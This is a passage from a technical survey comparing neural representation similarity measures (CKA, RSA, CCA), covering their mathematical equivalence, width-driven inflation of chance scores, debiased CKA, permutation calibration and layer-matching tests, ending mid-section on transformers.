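Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, called RSA and CKA "largely equivalent" once RSA includes a mean-centring step. Williams (2025) states the conditions for exact equality:

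- the similarities come from a positive definite kernel, meaning that they are dot products in some space, though not necessarily the space of the activations;
- the dissimilarities are the squared distances in that space, D_ij = K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij;
- one double-centres both RDMs and compares them with the cosine.

The four steps above also prove this general version, since none of them requires K_ij to be an ordinary dot product. Statisticians had published essentially the same result by 2013, but Williams thinks neuroscientists and deep learning researchers had mostly missed it.

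With a Gaussian kernel, the equality makes RBF CKA a centred RSA on distances that level off as points move further apart. Lin and Kriegeskorte had separately proposed a similar method, topological RSA, in 2024. It applies an increasing function that flattens out at large distances to the entries of an RDM. Mean squared CCA is also, up to a constant, a centred RSA on squared distances measured after rescaling every principal direction to the same variance.

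Results about one method therefore carry over to the other. Cortes and colleagues derived bounds on how many inputs one needs to estimate centred alignment accurately, and Williams points out that these bounds also apply to centred RSA. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) extends its analysis of CKA to centred RSA in the same way.

### How much the average distance counts

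Suppose one network has a single unit whose activations on three inputs are 1, −1 and 0, and another has a single unit whose activations on the same inputs are 1, 1 and −2. The two units are uncorrelated, so linear CKA is 0. The squared distances for the three pairs of inputs are (4, 1, 1) in the first network and (0, 9, 9) in the second. Their cosine similarity is 18/(√18 · √162), or 1/3, and their Pearson correlation is −1, because the pair that is furthest apart in the first network is the closest in the second.

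All three scores come from the same two lists, but they differ in how much weight they give each list's mean relative to its deviations from that mean. The first list is 2 plus (2, −1, −1), and the second is 6 plus (−6, 3, 3). In their dot product, the means contribute 3 · 2 · 6 = 36 and the deviations contribute −18. The plain cosine includes both contributions in full, so it is positive. The Pearson correlation leaves out the means, so it is negative. For three inputs, double-centring gives the means half the weight of the deviations, so the total is 18 − 18 = 0.

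Without centring, the cosine of squared distances has no natural zero. Williams notes that no arrangement of three points in a plane can bring it below 1/3, and calls this inflation arguably undesirable. He leaves open whether RSA should always include centring.

With more inputs, double-centring gives the average distance even less weight. The weights follow from a result in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020), which addresses a different problem, noise in brain recordings. An error in the recording of one stimulus affects every distance that involves that stimulus. With equal and independent noise on every stimulus and no true differences between them, two distances that share a stimulus have a correlation of 0.25, and two that share none are uncorrelated. The plain cosine treats all the distances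 as independent evidence, even though those that share a stimulus are correlated.

Their remedy is to whiten the distances, that is, to transform them so that the noise is independent and equally large in every direction. If d and m are the two lists of distances and V is the covariance of the noise in such a list, the whitened cosine is

$$\frac{d^{\top}V^{-1}m}{\sqrt{(d^{\top}V^{-1}d)\,(m^{\top}V^{-1}m)}}$$

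The noise is largest in the direction in which all distances grow or shrink together. With n stimuli, its variance there is n times as large as in most other directions. Its variance is n/2 times as large in the directions in which a single stimulus moves towards or away from all the others. Whitening divides by these variances, so with 40 stimuli the average distance has a fortieth of the weight of most other patterns.

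Diedrichsen and colleagues prove that the whitened cosine is identical to linear CKA if the distances are ordinary squared Euclidean distances, with no correction for noise, and V is the covariance for noise that is independent and equally strong across stimuli. If some stimuli are noisier than others, V changes and the two measures are no longer identical. Noise also biases the distances upward, which can be corrected by estimating each distance from independent repetitions of the experiment. The whitened cosine then becomes an unbiased variant of CKA, which they call the whitened unbiased RDM cosine similarity (WUC).

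They simulated three brain-imaging experiments, two on finger movements and one on 92 images, and checked how often each measure picked the model that had generated the data. Whitening made the measures clearly more accurate, in many cases almost as accurate as the best possible statistical test. This is a good argument for using CKA-like weights in neuroscience. The argument is weaker for artificial networks, whose activations usually have no measurement noise to whiten.

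But their advice on reading the scores is useful for both fields. The WUC has an expected value of 0 only if the model assigns zero distance to every pair of stimuli that the brain distinguishes. Hardly any model does that, so the scores are often close to 1 even for poor models. They recommend comparing each model with a null model in which all stimuli are equally far apart. Linear CKA has the same structure, so a raw value of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline.

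### What breaks the equality in ordinary RSA

Besides omitting the centring, RSA users commonly make several other choices, each of which breaks the equality with linear CKA in a different way.

**Correlation distance** changes the activations themselves. Take each row of X, subtract its mean over the units and scale it to length 1, and call the result z_i. The Pearson correlation between two rows is then z_i · z_j, and

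$$1-r_{ij}=\tfrac12\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2$$

RSA with correlation distance becomes linear CKA on the normalised rows if the distance matrices are double-centred and compared by cosine similarity. It is not linear CKA on X, because normalisation removes each row's mean and scale, and later centring cannot restore them. For example, inputs with activations (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) are at correlation distance 0, although the Euclidean distance between them is about 34. Cosine distance also removes each row's scale, but it does not subtract the row mean.

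Unsquared Euclidean distance is a milder change. It also corresponds to a positive definite kernel, though not the linear one. The cosine similarity between two double-centred matrices of these distances is the square of their distance correlation. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of representational similarity measures, includes distance correlation as a separate measure.

The equality between CKA and RSA does not extend to Spearman RSA, even though rank correlation gives the same score whether or not the distances are squared. A kernel's value for two inputs depends only on their activations, but the rank of the distance between them depends on all the other distances in the table. Williams leaves Spearman RSA out of his analysis because it is difficult to treat mathematically.

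**Dropping the diagonal** is harmless for a raw RDM, whose diagonal is all zeros. It matters after double-centring, because the diagonal of HKH holds each input's squared distance from the average input. In the example with three inputs and uncorrelated units, CKA is 0, but the cosine of the off-diagonal entries of the centred Gram matrices is −1/3. Existing RSA programs typically read only one triangle of the matrix, so adding centring to them may still not give CKA.

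The Pearson correlation **subtracts only the off-diagonal mean**. This helps if noise has added the same amount to every distance, but it discards the zero point. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated two models that sorted the stimuli into the same categories but differed in the ratio of within-category to between-category distances. The Pearson correlation picked the right model half the time, no better than chance. The cosine with unbiased distances could distinguish the models.

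### Four inputs on which the measures disagree

The scores can be far apart. In a small example, a reference network and two candidate networks each have one unit and receive the same four inputs.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 1 | 3 | 100 |
| Candidate A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Candidate B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6.1 |

Candidate A reverses the order of only the first three inputs. Candidate B changes only the fourth, from 100 to 6.1. With one unit per network, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two rows of numbers.

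| Measure | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.998 | 0.81 |
| RSA, squared distances, cosine | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| RSA, Euclidean distances, Pearson | 0.999 | 0.81 |
| RSA, Euclidean distances, Spearman | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Candidate A is almost identical to the reference under linear CKA, and candidate B is clearly less similar. Spearman RSA reverses this ranking, with a perfect match for B and a mediocre one for A.

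Linear CKA is high when the large differences between inputs have the same proportions in both networks. In the reference, the fourth input is about 100 away from the others, which lie within 3 of each other. Candidate A reproduces this pattern almost exactly, and its reversal of the other three inputs is tiny by comparison. In candidate B, the fourth input is only about twice as far out as the third, so the proportions don't match the reference.

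Spearman RSA is high when the pairs of inputs, sorted by distance, come in the same order in both representations. The six distances are 1, 2, 3, 97, 99 and 100 in the reference, and 1, 2, 3, 3.1, 5.1 and 6.1 for the same pairs in candidate B. The order is the same, so the score is 1. It would also be 1 if candidate B's fourth input were at 7 or at a million.

Both answers are valid, but for different questions. If input 4 is the only one from another category and the question is whether the networks separate the categories equally strongly, CKA gives the more useful ranking. If the question is whether the networks agree on which inputs resemble each other most, the ranks are a better guide, though not a perfect one. Most of candidate A's loss under Spearman comes from the pairs at distances 97 and 100 changing places. This swap changes each distance by only about 3 per cent, yet it lowers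 the correlation four times as much as the swap of the pairs at distances 1 and 2, where one distance doubles and the other halves.

In the Pearson row, RSA uses the same distances as Spearman RSA but orders the candidates as CKA does. The order therefore reverses because Spearman compares the ranks of the distances instead of their sizes. A paper that reports a conflict between "CKA" and "RSA" may have found a conflict between two comparators rather than between the two methods.

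The fourth input determines the CKA ranking. Without it, candidate B is identical to the reference and scores 1, while candidate A drops to 0.86. A few extreme inputs can also dominate the CKA score in much larger samples.

### The same information, a different score

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, ask how different ways of comparing networks are related. They write both measures as cosines between processed versions of the same two Gram matrices:

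$$\mathrm{CKA}=\cos(HKH,\,HLH),\qquad \mathrm{RSA}=\cos(\Pi K,\,\Pi L)$$

The operation Π sets the diagonal of a matrix to zero and subtracts the mean of the off-diagonal entries from each of them. Using it gives Pearson RSA on dot products instead of distances. The corresponding step in CKA, called a projection, keeps the diagonal and removes the effect of adding a constant to any unit's activations, which Π does not fully remove. For the photographs, the Pearson correlation between the two networks' raw dot products is 0.95, and it rises to 1 after each unit is centred.

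They argue that raw RSA and raw CKA still usually rise and fall together. This is plausible because both start from the Gram matrix, which is a sum with one term for each unit, K = Σ f_j f_jᵀ, where f_j is the list of unit j's activations over the inputs. If a unit's activations become larger, or the network contains more copies of it, its term gets more weight in both scores. In brain data from *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), the CKA and Pearson RSA scores of brain regions correlated at 0.91.

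The weights of these terms also explain how two networks can hold the same information and still score low. Yamins and Nayebi call two layers weakly aligned if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns the activations of one into those of the other without losing information. Layers are strongly aligned if their individual units match up, apart from their scale and the number of copies. The paper's main theorem is that, for networks that have no unnecessary units and solve a sufficiently hard task, weak alignment at two successive layers implies strong alignment. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the choice of measure matters less than people think, except for raw RSA and raw CKA.

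The counterexample for RSA is simple, and it works for CKA too. Network A has two units, f₁ and f₂. Network B has M copies of f₁ and one f₂, and the next layer divides its weight for f₁ equally among the copies, so both networks compute the same function. An affine map turns A's activations into B's exactly. If f₁ and f₂ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{linear}}=\frac{M+1}{\sqrt{2\,(M^2+1)}}$$

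Linear CKA is 0.95 with two copies and 0.77 with ten, and it approaches 0.71 as the number of copies grows. It can fall much further with more features. If two networks have the same 100 uncorrelated features of equal variance, but one network has 100 copies of one feature, linear CKA is about 0.20. CCA is 1 in all these cases, because it ignores invertible linear maps and duplicates add no new direction.

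The copies change the geometry by moving inputs that differ in f₁ further apart. CKA correctly detects this change, but the change does not mean that the networks use different features.

Yamins and Nayebi show that a corrected score avoids the problem. One version reduces each network to its distinct, necessary units and scales each unit to length 1 before computing the Gram matrix. Under the conditions of their theorem, exact weak alignment at two successive layers then guarantees a score of 1 for both RSA and CKA. The proof can assume that the necessary units are known, but applying the score to a large trained network would require finding them. The theorem also covers only networks with ReLU or softplus activations, not transformers as such.

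Brain recordings can have the same problem even if the two brains are identical. Suppose a brain area consists of 16 patches, each with its own kind of response, that make equal and unrelated contributions to the Gram matrix. Electrodes that cover only one patch then give an RSA score of 1/√16, or 0.25, against the whole area, no matter how many cells they record from that patch.

### Angles that satisfy the axioms of a distance

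People often convert CKA into a distance by computing 1 − CKA, for example to cluster networks. To be a metric, a distance must be symmetric, be zero only between representations that count as the same, and satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that the distance from X to Z is never greater than the distance from X to Y plus the distance from Y to Z. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that the usual measures based on CKA, RSA and CCA are symmetric but violate the triangle inequality.

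Let f₁ and f₂ again be two uncorrelated features of equal variance. Network X has only f₁, network Z has only f₂, and network Y has both. Linear CKA is 0.71 between X and Y, 0.71 between Y and Z, and 0 between X and Z. If 1 − CKA is used as a distance, the distances from X to Y and from Y to Z add up to 0.58, which is less than the distance of 1 from X to Z. A clustering algorithm that groups X and Z because both are close to Y therefore groups two networks that share no features.

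The remedy is to use the angle itself instead of its cosine:

$$\theta(X,Y)=\arccos\big(\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)\big)$$

In the example the angles are 45°, 45° and 90°, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. Williams and colleagues prove that the inequality holds for every cosine. To see why, we can split X and Z each into a part along Y and a part at right angles to Y. The parts along Y contribute cos θ_XY · cos θ_YZ to the cosine between X and Z. The remaining parts can lower it by at most sin θ_XY · sin θ_YZ. So cos θ_XZ is at least cos(θ_XY + θ_YZ), which means that θ_XZ is at most θ_XY + θ_YZ.

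The same conversion works for RSA with a cosine, Pearson or Spearman comparator, because a Pearson correlation is the cosine between two mean-centred lists and a Spearman correlation is a Pearson correlation of ranks. For CCA, Williams and colleagues take the arccosine of the mean canonical correlation, which is the Procrustes angle between the two representations after every principal direction has been rescaled to the same variance. Their framework also covers many degrees of partial rescaling.

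The arccosine converts similarity scores to angles, where smaller angles mean greater similarity. This doesn't change which of two pairs of networks is more similar, but it spreads out the scores near 1. A CKA of 0.99 becomes an angle of 8°, and a CKA of 0.90 becomes 26°. The meaning of a zero angle still depends on the measure. For Spearman RSA, it means only that the distances are in the same order, so candidate B is at an angle of zero from the reference even though its fourth input has moved from 100 to 6.1.

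## How width and sample size inflate CKA

Units in two unrelated networks almost always have some correlation on a finite set of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, the correlation between two unrelated units is typically about 0.03 in magnitude, which is negligible for a single pair. But linear CKA squares the covariances, so positive and negative values can't cancel, and sums the squares over all pairs of units. Two layers of 4,096 units have almost 17 million such pairs. If their activations on the 1,024 inputs are random numbers, linear CKA is about 0.80.

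### The chance baseline

The chance baseline of a measure is its average score for two unrelated representations. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) calculate the numerator of linear CKA for the simple case where all units of both representations are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1. If x and y are the activations of one unit from each representation on the n inputs, their sample covariance is xᵀHy/(n−1), where H is the centring matrix.

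1. Hold x fixed and average over y. The entries of y are independent with variance 1, so the average of (xᵀHy)² is xᵀHHx, which equals xᵀHx because centring twice is the same as centring once.
2. Averaging over x then gives the trace of H, which is n − 1.
3. Dividing by (n−1)² gives an expected squared covariance of 1/(n−1).
4. There are d_x · d_y pairs of units, so the expected total is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert S_{XY}\rVert_F^2=\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

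The denominator of CKA needs the same sum within each network. Suppose both have d units. Each of the d units has a covariance of about 1 with itself, and each of the roughly d² pairs of different units adds an accidental 1/n. The sum of squares is therefore about d + d²/n for each network. Dividing the numerator by this gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{d^2/n}{d+d^2/n}=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

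Gröger and colleagues state only that the baseline grows in proportion to d/n. That is accurate while there are many more inputs than units. Once d approaches n, the accidental covariances inside each network enlarge the denominator too, and the baseline levels off towards 1. For layers of different widths, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, give the general formula

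$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+n/d_x)(1+n/d_y)}}$$

The table shows the baseline for two layers of equal width.

| Inputs | Width 768 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 50,000 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Keeping the baseline below 0.05 takes 19 times as many inputs as units, or about 78,000 inputs at width 4,096.

Statisticians had already found this problem with the RV coefficient. *Tests of independence and Beyond* (Josse and Holmes, 2013) describes a simulation in which Smilde and colleagues slowly increased the correlation between two initially uncorrelated tables. The RV coefficient rose only from 0.85 to 0.99. With 20 observations and 100 variables per table, one of the sizes in that work, d/(n+d) is 0.83.

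### Effective dimension replaces width

Real units are neither independent nor equally variable, so width alone may exaggerate the problem. The calculation can be redone for unequal variances. Let λ_i be the eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix of X. The total variance Σλ_i takes the place of d_x in the numerator. Within X, the sum of squared covariances becomes about Σλ_i² + (Σλ_i)²/n if the activations are roughly normally distributed. The variances then enter the result only through the effective dimension,

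$$\gamma=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

which is roughly the number of directions that carry the variance. If both representations have effective dimension γ, the baseline is

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{\gamma}{n+\gamma}$$

This is the earlier formula with γ in place of d. The two are equal when all directions have equal variance; otherwise γ is smaller, often much smaller. Suppose the second direction has half the variance of the first, the third has a third of the variance of the first, and so on. A layer with 4,096 such directions has an effective dimension of only 48, and one with 768 has 32. With 1,024 inputs, the baselines are then 0.04 and 0.03 instead of 0.80 and 0.43. These figures are calculated from an assumed pattern of variances, not measured on trained networks. They suggest that a wide layer with most of its variance in a few directions inflates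 CKA far less than its width implies, and that it is better to compute the effective dimension before worrying about width.

There is also an exact result, which needs no assumption about the distribution of the activations. Josse and Holmes give the average RV coefficient over all ways of shuffling the rows of one table, which breaks the pairing between the two sets of activations:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{linear}}]=\frac{\sqrt{\beta_x\,\beta_y}}{n-1}$$

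Here β_x and β_y are effective dimensions computed from the sample covariances. A sample of n inputs spans at most n − 1 directions, so β is usually smaller than γ and is approximately nγ/(n+γ). Substituting this value recovers the approximate baseline.

The exact formula comes from averaging over all shuffles of the inputs. Each shuffle reorders the rows and columns of the second network's centred Gram matrix, so in the average all diagonal entries are equal, and so are all off-diagonal entries. The rows still sum to zero, so the average must be a multiple of H, which describes an arrangement where all inputs are equally far apart. The chance baseline is therefore the product of two cosines, one between each network's centred Gram matrix and H. It is high when both networks space their inputs almost equally, as points scattered over many dimensions do regardless of what they represent.

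That argument does not require the Gram matrix to contain dot products, so it also holds for RBF CKA, including at the narrow bandwidths where almost any two representations score close to 1.

*Exact first moments of the RV coefficient by invariant orthogonal integration* (2022) obtains the same average by a different route and also derives the skewness of chance scores, which is typically positive. Unusually high chance scores are therefore more common than they would be if the distribution were symmetric.

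### Inflation of a genuine similarity

It would be convenient if width mattered only for unrelated networks, but a real similarity is inflated as well. Gröger and colleagues construct two representations that have a signal in common. Each has d units, and each input's activations are

$$x_i=\sqrt{\rho}\,u_i+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,v_i,\qquad y_i=\sqrt{\rho}\,u_i+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,w_i$$

where u_i, v_i and w_i are independent lists of d standard normal numbers. Both networks receive the signal u_i, and each adds noise of its own. The true linear CKA, with unlimited inputs, is ρ² at every width. Gröger and colleagues prove that with a fixed number of inputs the measured score nevertheless tends to 1 as d grows, however small ρ is. The reason is the equal spacing again. As the width increases, each Gram matrix divided by d tends to the identity matrix, so both centred matrices tend to H.

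The theorem describes only the limit, but the same approximations as before give the score at ordinary widths:

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\rho^2+(1-\rho^2)\,\frac{d}{n+d}$$

The measured score is thus the true one plus a share of the remaining distance to 1, and that share is the chance baseline. For 1,024 inputs the formula gives these scores:

| True linear CKA | Width 128 | Width 768 | Width 4,096 |
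|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

Two unrelated layers of width 4,096 have a higher raw CKA here than two layers of width 768 whose true similarity is 0.50. Ranking model pairs by raw CKA could therefore mostly order them by width, or more exactly by effective dimension.

### Debiased CKA

Most of the inflation comes from the diagonals of the two Gram matrices. A diagonal entry is an input's dot product with itself, which is never negative, so the product of two matching diagonal entries adds to the score whether or not the networks are related. For unrelated representations, the products of off-diagonal entries are as often negative as positive and average about zero. Chun and colleagues explain that population HSIC is an average over pairs of *different* inputs. The ordinary estimate is biased because it also pairs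 each input with itself.

Song, Smola and colleagues (2007), in *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation*, had derived an estimate without this flaw. They wanted to pick out the input variables most useful for predicting a label, and used HSIC to score them. Let K̃ and L̃ be the two Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero. The estimate is

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right]$$

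The first term compares the off-diagonal entries. The other two account for centring, with divisors adjusted for the missing diagonal. Song and colleagues prove that the average of HSIC_u over random samples of inputs equals the population HSIC. The formula needs at least four inputs, so it cannot be applied to the earlier example of three photographs.

Debiased CKA replaces all three HSIC terms in ordinary CKA with HSIC_u. Kornblith and colleagues added it in an updated version of their paper. It works with any kernel. It can fall slightly below zero, because an estimate that averages zero for unrelated representations must sometimes be negative. "Debiased" is more accurate than "unbiased", because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself exactly unbiased.

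The correction was slow to spread. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) set out to show what happens without it. They first compared a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random tables that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose steeply with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed at zero. The formula for unequal widths gives a rise from 0.07 to 0.71, which is the limit for random data when the first table has 1,024 columns. Random data can only score close to 1 when both tables have many more columns than rows.

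Murphy and colleagues then turned to brain recordings, which have few inputs and many measurements for each. Three people had viewed images of 720 kinds of object in an fMRI scanner, which records blood flow in thousands of voxels. Three others had viewed 1,854 kinds during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records magnetic fields outside the head. Using one image of each kind, Murphy and colleagues compared these recordings with the layers of two image networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. They repeated each comparison with the recordings shuffled, so that each image was paired with the response to another image, and again with random numbers in place of the recordings.

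Ordinary CKA gave high scores even to the random numbers. It scored correctly paired fMRI recordings only slightly above shuffled ones, and scored correctly paired and shuffled MEG recordings the same. Debiased CKA was zero for random data, shuffled data and correctly paired MEG data, and slightly positive for correctly paired fMRI data. Only the debiased scores showed the pattern found in earlier research, in which early visual areas resemble early layers and later areas resemble later layers.

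The number of voxels can also distort comparisons between brain areas. The primary visual cortex had 997 voxels on average and the left fusiform face area had 112. If the voxels were independent and equally variable, the formula would give the visual cortex about twice the chance score of the face area against any given layer.

The shuffling formula can explain why shuffled brain recordings and random numbers got different ordinary CKA scores. Shuffling a recording leaves its effective dimension, and therefore its chance score, unchanged, while random numbers have a different effective dimension and so a different chance score. This explanation is simpler than Murphy and colleagues' suggestion that ordinary CKA responds partly to a general structure of brain data, because it requires nothing specific to brains.

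### Permutation calibration of a single score

Shuffling can also serve as a correction in its own right. Gröger and colleagues propose to calibrate a score against the scores that the same two representations get when their inputs no longer match:

1. Compute the observed score s for X and Y.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y and compute the score again. Repeat this with K = 200 random shuffles.
3. Sort the 201 scores, including the observed one, and take the 191st from the bottom as the threshold τ. This corresponds to a significance level of 5 per cent.
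4. Report

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right)$$

where s_max is the highest value the measure can take, which is 1 for CKA. A score no higher than the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1.

In the table above, two layers of width 768 with a true similarity of 0.25 have a raw score of 0.57. With this many inputs and units, the threshold would be only slightly above the baseline of 0.43. Using the baseline as the threshold gives a calibrated score of (0.57 − 0.43)/(1 − 0.43), or about 0.25. The calibration recovers the true value here because it almost exactly reverses the formula for the inflated score.

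Josse and Holmes trace one such shuffling test to Mantel, who in 1967 correlated the entries of two distance tables and compared the result with those from shuffled data. His statistic is the same as RSA with a Pearson correlation. Josse and Holmes also warn that the test must shuffle whole inputs, because shuffling the entries of the n-by-n table separately would allow many arrangements that no reordering of the inputs can produce.

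Gröger and colleagues tested their procedure on independent random data with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 units. The calibrated scores stayed at zero, even when the data had many more extreme values than a normal distribution, and the false positive rate was at most 5 per cent. With 1,024 inputs, the calibrated scores closely matched debiased CKA, both with and without a common signal. This agreement is reassuring because debiased CKA removes the diagonal algebraically, whereas calibration estimates its effect by shuffling. The threshold settled after about 50 shuffles, but the calibrated score needed 100 to 200, so they recommend at least 200. Shuffling adds little computation for CKA because it only reorders an existing Gram matrix. On an old graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers.

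They also compared trained models of different widths within each of two families of vision transformers (transformers that process images), DINOv2 and AugReg, using the same 1,024 images. The threshold rose with the combined width of the two layers (correlation 0.88), so wider models in these families do have higher chance scores. This is useful because the calculation with unequal variances didn't settle whether effective dimension grows with width in real networks. But the correlation doesn't show how large the thresholds were, and nobody knows the true similarity of these models, so the check can't show that the calibrated scores are right.

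For linear or RBF CKA, debiasing has much the same effect as calibration but needs only one computation. Calibration also gives a p-value and works for measures without a known correction, such as Procrustes distance. It assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. Frames from the same video or sentences from the same document are not, so researchers have to restrict the shuffles, for example to inputs within a group. The threshold for a single layer pair is also too low if a researcher picks the best of many pairs, which matters most when comparing models of different depth.

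### When the recorded units are only a sample

Debiasing corrects for having too few inputs. Having too few units causes an error in the opposite direction, which matters when the recorded units stand in for a much larger population, as electrodes in a brain do. Chun and colleagues show that debiased CKA then comes out too low. If two populations have effective dimensions γ_a and γ_b, and one records Q_a and Q_b units from them, the average debiased score is approximately

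$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\dfrac{\gamma_a-1}{Q_a}\right)\left(1+\dfrac{\gamma_b-1}{Q_b}\right)}}$$

provided that all units have the same variance. With 200 units from each of two perfectly aligned populations of effective dimension 300, debiased CKA is about 0.40 instead of 1.

The cause resembles the diagonal problem. The denominator of CKA sums squared covariances over pairs of units within one network, including each unit paired with itself. In a small sample, these self-pairs make up too much of the sum. Chun and colleagues propose an estimator that leaves out the self-pairs of both units and inputs.

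They tested it on recordings from two monkeys with about 1,000 electrodes each. They first split the electrodes in one brain area into two separate sets, whose true similarity should be 1 on average. Ordinary and debiased CKA both fell well below 1 and changed with the number of electrodes, while the new estimator was close to 1 even with few electrodes. Between the two animals, the new estimator gave similarities of about 0.6 for V1, the primary visual cortex, 0.45 for the intermediate area V4, and 0.3 for the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing.

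Chun and colleagues therefore object, correctly, to how Murphy and colleagues interpret their random tables. Debiased CKA is zero for unrelated data of any width, but it still depends on the number of units when the data are related, because the error is a multiple of the true similarity. It is less clear whether this matters for artificial networks, since a researcher can usually record every unit of a layer and then has no larger population to estimate.

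Simulations with random networks show how much this choice matters. Gröger and colleagues fed the same random inputs to two unrelated random networks and treated any similarity between them as spurious. Raw CKA rose with width, while the calibrated score stayed at zero. Chun and colleagues used nearly the same set-up, with random linear units, but set the true CKA at 1, because with enough units both layers would reproduce the arrangement of the inputs. By their formula, debiased CKA between two such layers is near zero only if the inputs have many more dimensions than the layers have units. It would be high for wide layers and low-dimensional inputs. That similarity would be real, but it would come from the inputs rather than from anything the networks had learned.

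### Why RSA with a rank correlation has a flat baseline

Gröger and colleagues also computed RSA with a Spearman correlation in the simulations with independent random data. Its chance baseline stayed near zero at every width without correction. They attribute this to the way a correlation normalises the dissimilarities.

Shuffling the inputs of one network gives each pair of inputs the dissimilarity of a random pair, so each pair's average dissimilarity over all shuffles is the mean of the list. The Pearson correlation subtracts this mean, and the Spearman correlation subtracts the mean of the ranks, so the average RSA score over all shuffles is exactly zero. This holds at any width, because both correlations remove the common distance that raises the baseline of CKA in wide layers.

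RSA's protection against this inflation comes from the comparator it uses. If we compare the squared distances with a plain cosine, which does not subtract their mean, two unrelated representations with d independent units score about d/(d+2). At width 768 this score is 0.997, which is far more inflated than CKA's.

RSA also captures real similarity without inflating it, at least in the example with a common signal. Given enough inputs, the Pearson correlation between the two lists of squared distances there is about ρ² at any width, which matches the true linear CKA. Individual scores still vary around the average, so with a few dozen inputs an RSA score of 0.1 may be due to chance, and comparing it with shuffled data is as worthwhile as for CKA.

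## Tests in which the right answer is known

A chance baseline only shows how a measure scores unrelated representations. To test whether the measure also detects similarity, researchers need trained networks whose similarity they already know. They have no independent way to establish it, so every such test rests on an assumption, for example that layers at the same depth correspond, or that networks with different accuracies have different representations.

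### Matching layers between convolutional networks

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small convolutional image classifier on CIFAR-10, identical except for their starting weights. For each layer of each network, they searched every other network for the most similar layer, which should be the one in the same position. A measure's accuracy is the share of searches that find the right layer. The test leaves out the last of the ten layers, which produces the class scores, so guessing among the other nine would be right about 11 per cent of the time.

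| Measure | Correct matches (%) |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 |
| SVCCA, better of two versions | 15.1 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 of the median distance | 80.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 | 99.1 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 | 99.3 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |

Linear CKA divides linear HSIC by a normalising term, which raises the accuracy from 22 to 99 per cent. Without this term, a layer with large activations gets a high score against almost every other layer. The weak result at a bandwidth of 0.2 fits the earlier observation that a narrow kernel pushes all scores towards 1, which makes layers harder to tell apart.

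The CCA variants did about as well as guessing, or as always picking the same layer, probably because the layers differ in width. The first layers of these networks produce 16 values at each of 32 × 32 positions, or 16,384 activations per image, while the last hidden layer has 64. If each activation counts as a unit, the chance score of mean squared CCA with 50,000 training images is about 0.33 when the wider layer is one of the first, and close to zero when both layers are narrow. CCA may therefore have favoured wide layers whatever they contained. Kornblith and colleagues also tried SVCCA with a range of cut-offs for discarding low-variance directions, but it did not recover the order of the layers with any of them.

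The test assumes, plausibly, that layers at the same depth perform the same function in networks that share an architecture and a training task. A measure passes if it scores each layer's counterpart above the other layers. A measure that scored every pair of layers between 0.90 and 0.95 could still identify every counterpart, so the 99.3 per cent accuracy does not show whether a CKA of 0.9 is high.

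Layers in networks of different depths have no agreed counterparts. When Kornblith and colleagues compared such networks using linear CKA, the extra layers of the deeper network fitted in between the layers of the shallower one. The other measures they tried showed no meaningful pattern. The linear CKA result is easier to believe, but there is no known answer to check it against.

### Matching layers between transformers

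In an appendix to the same paper, Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on transformers, and the results were much less one-sided. They trained ten models to translate English into German and compared the models' encoders, which read the English sentence. Each encoder has 12 sublayers, alternating between attention and feed-forward. The inputs were 3,000 sentences containing 75,804 tokens, and each token had one row in the activation matrix.

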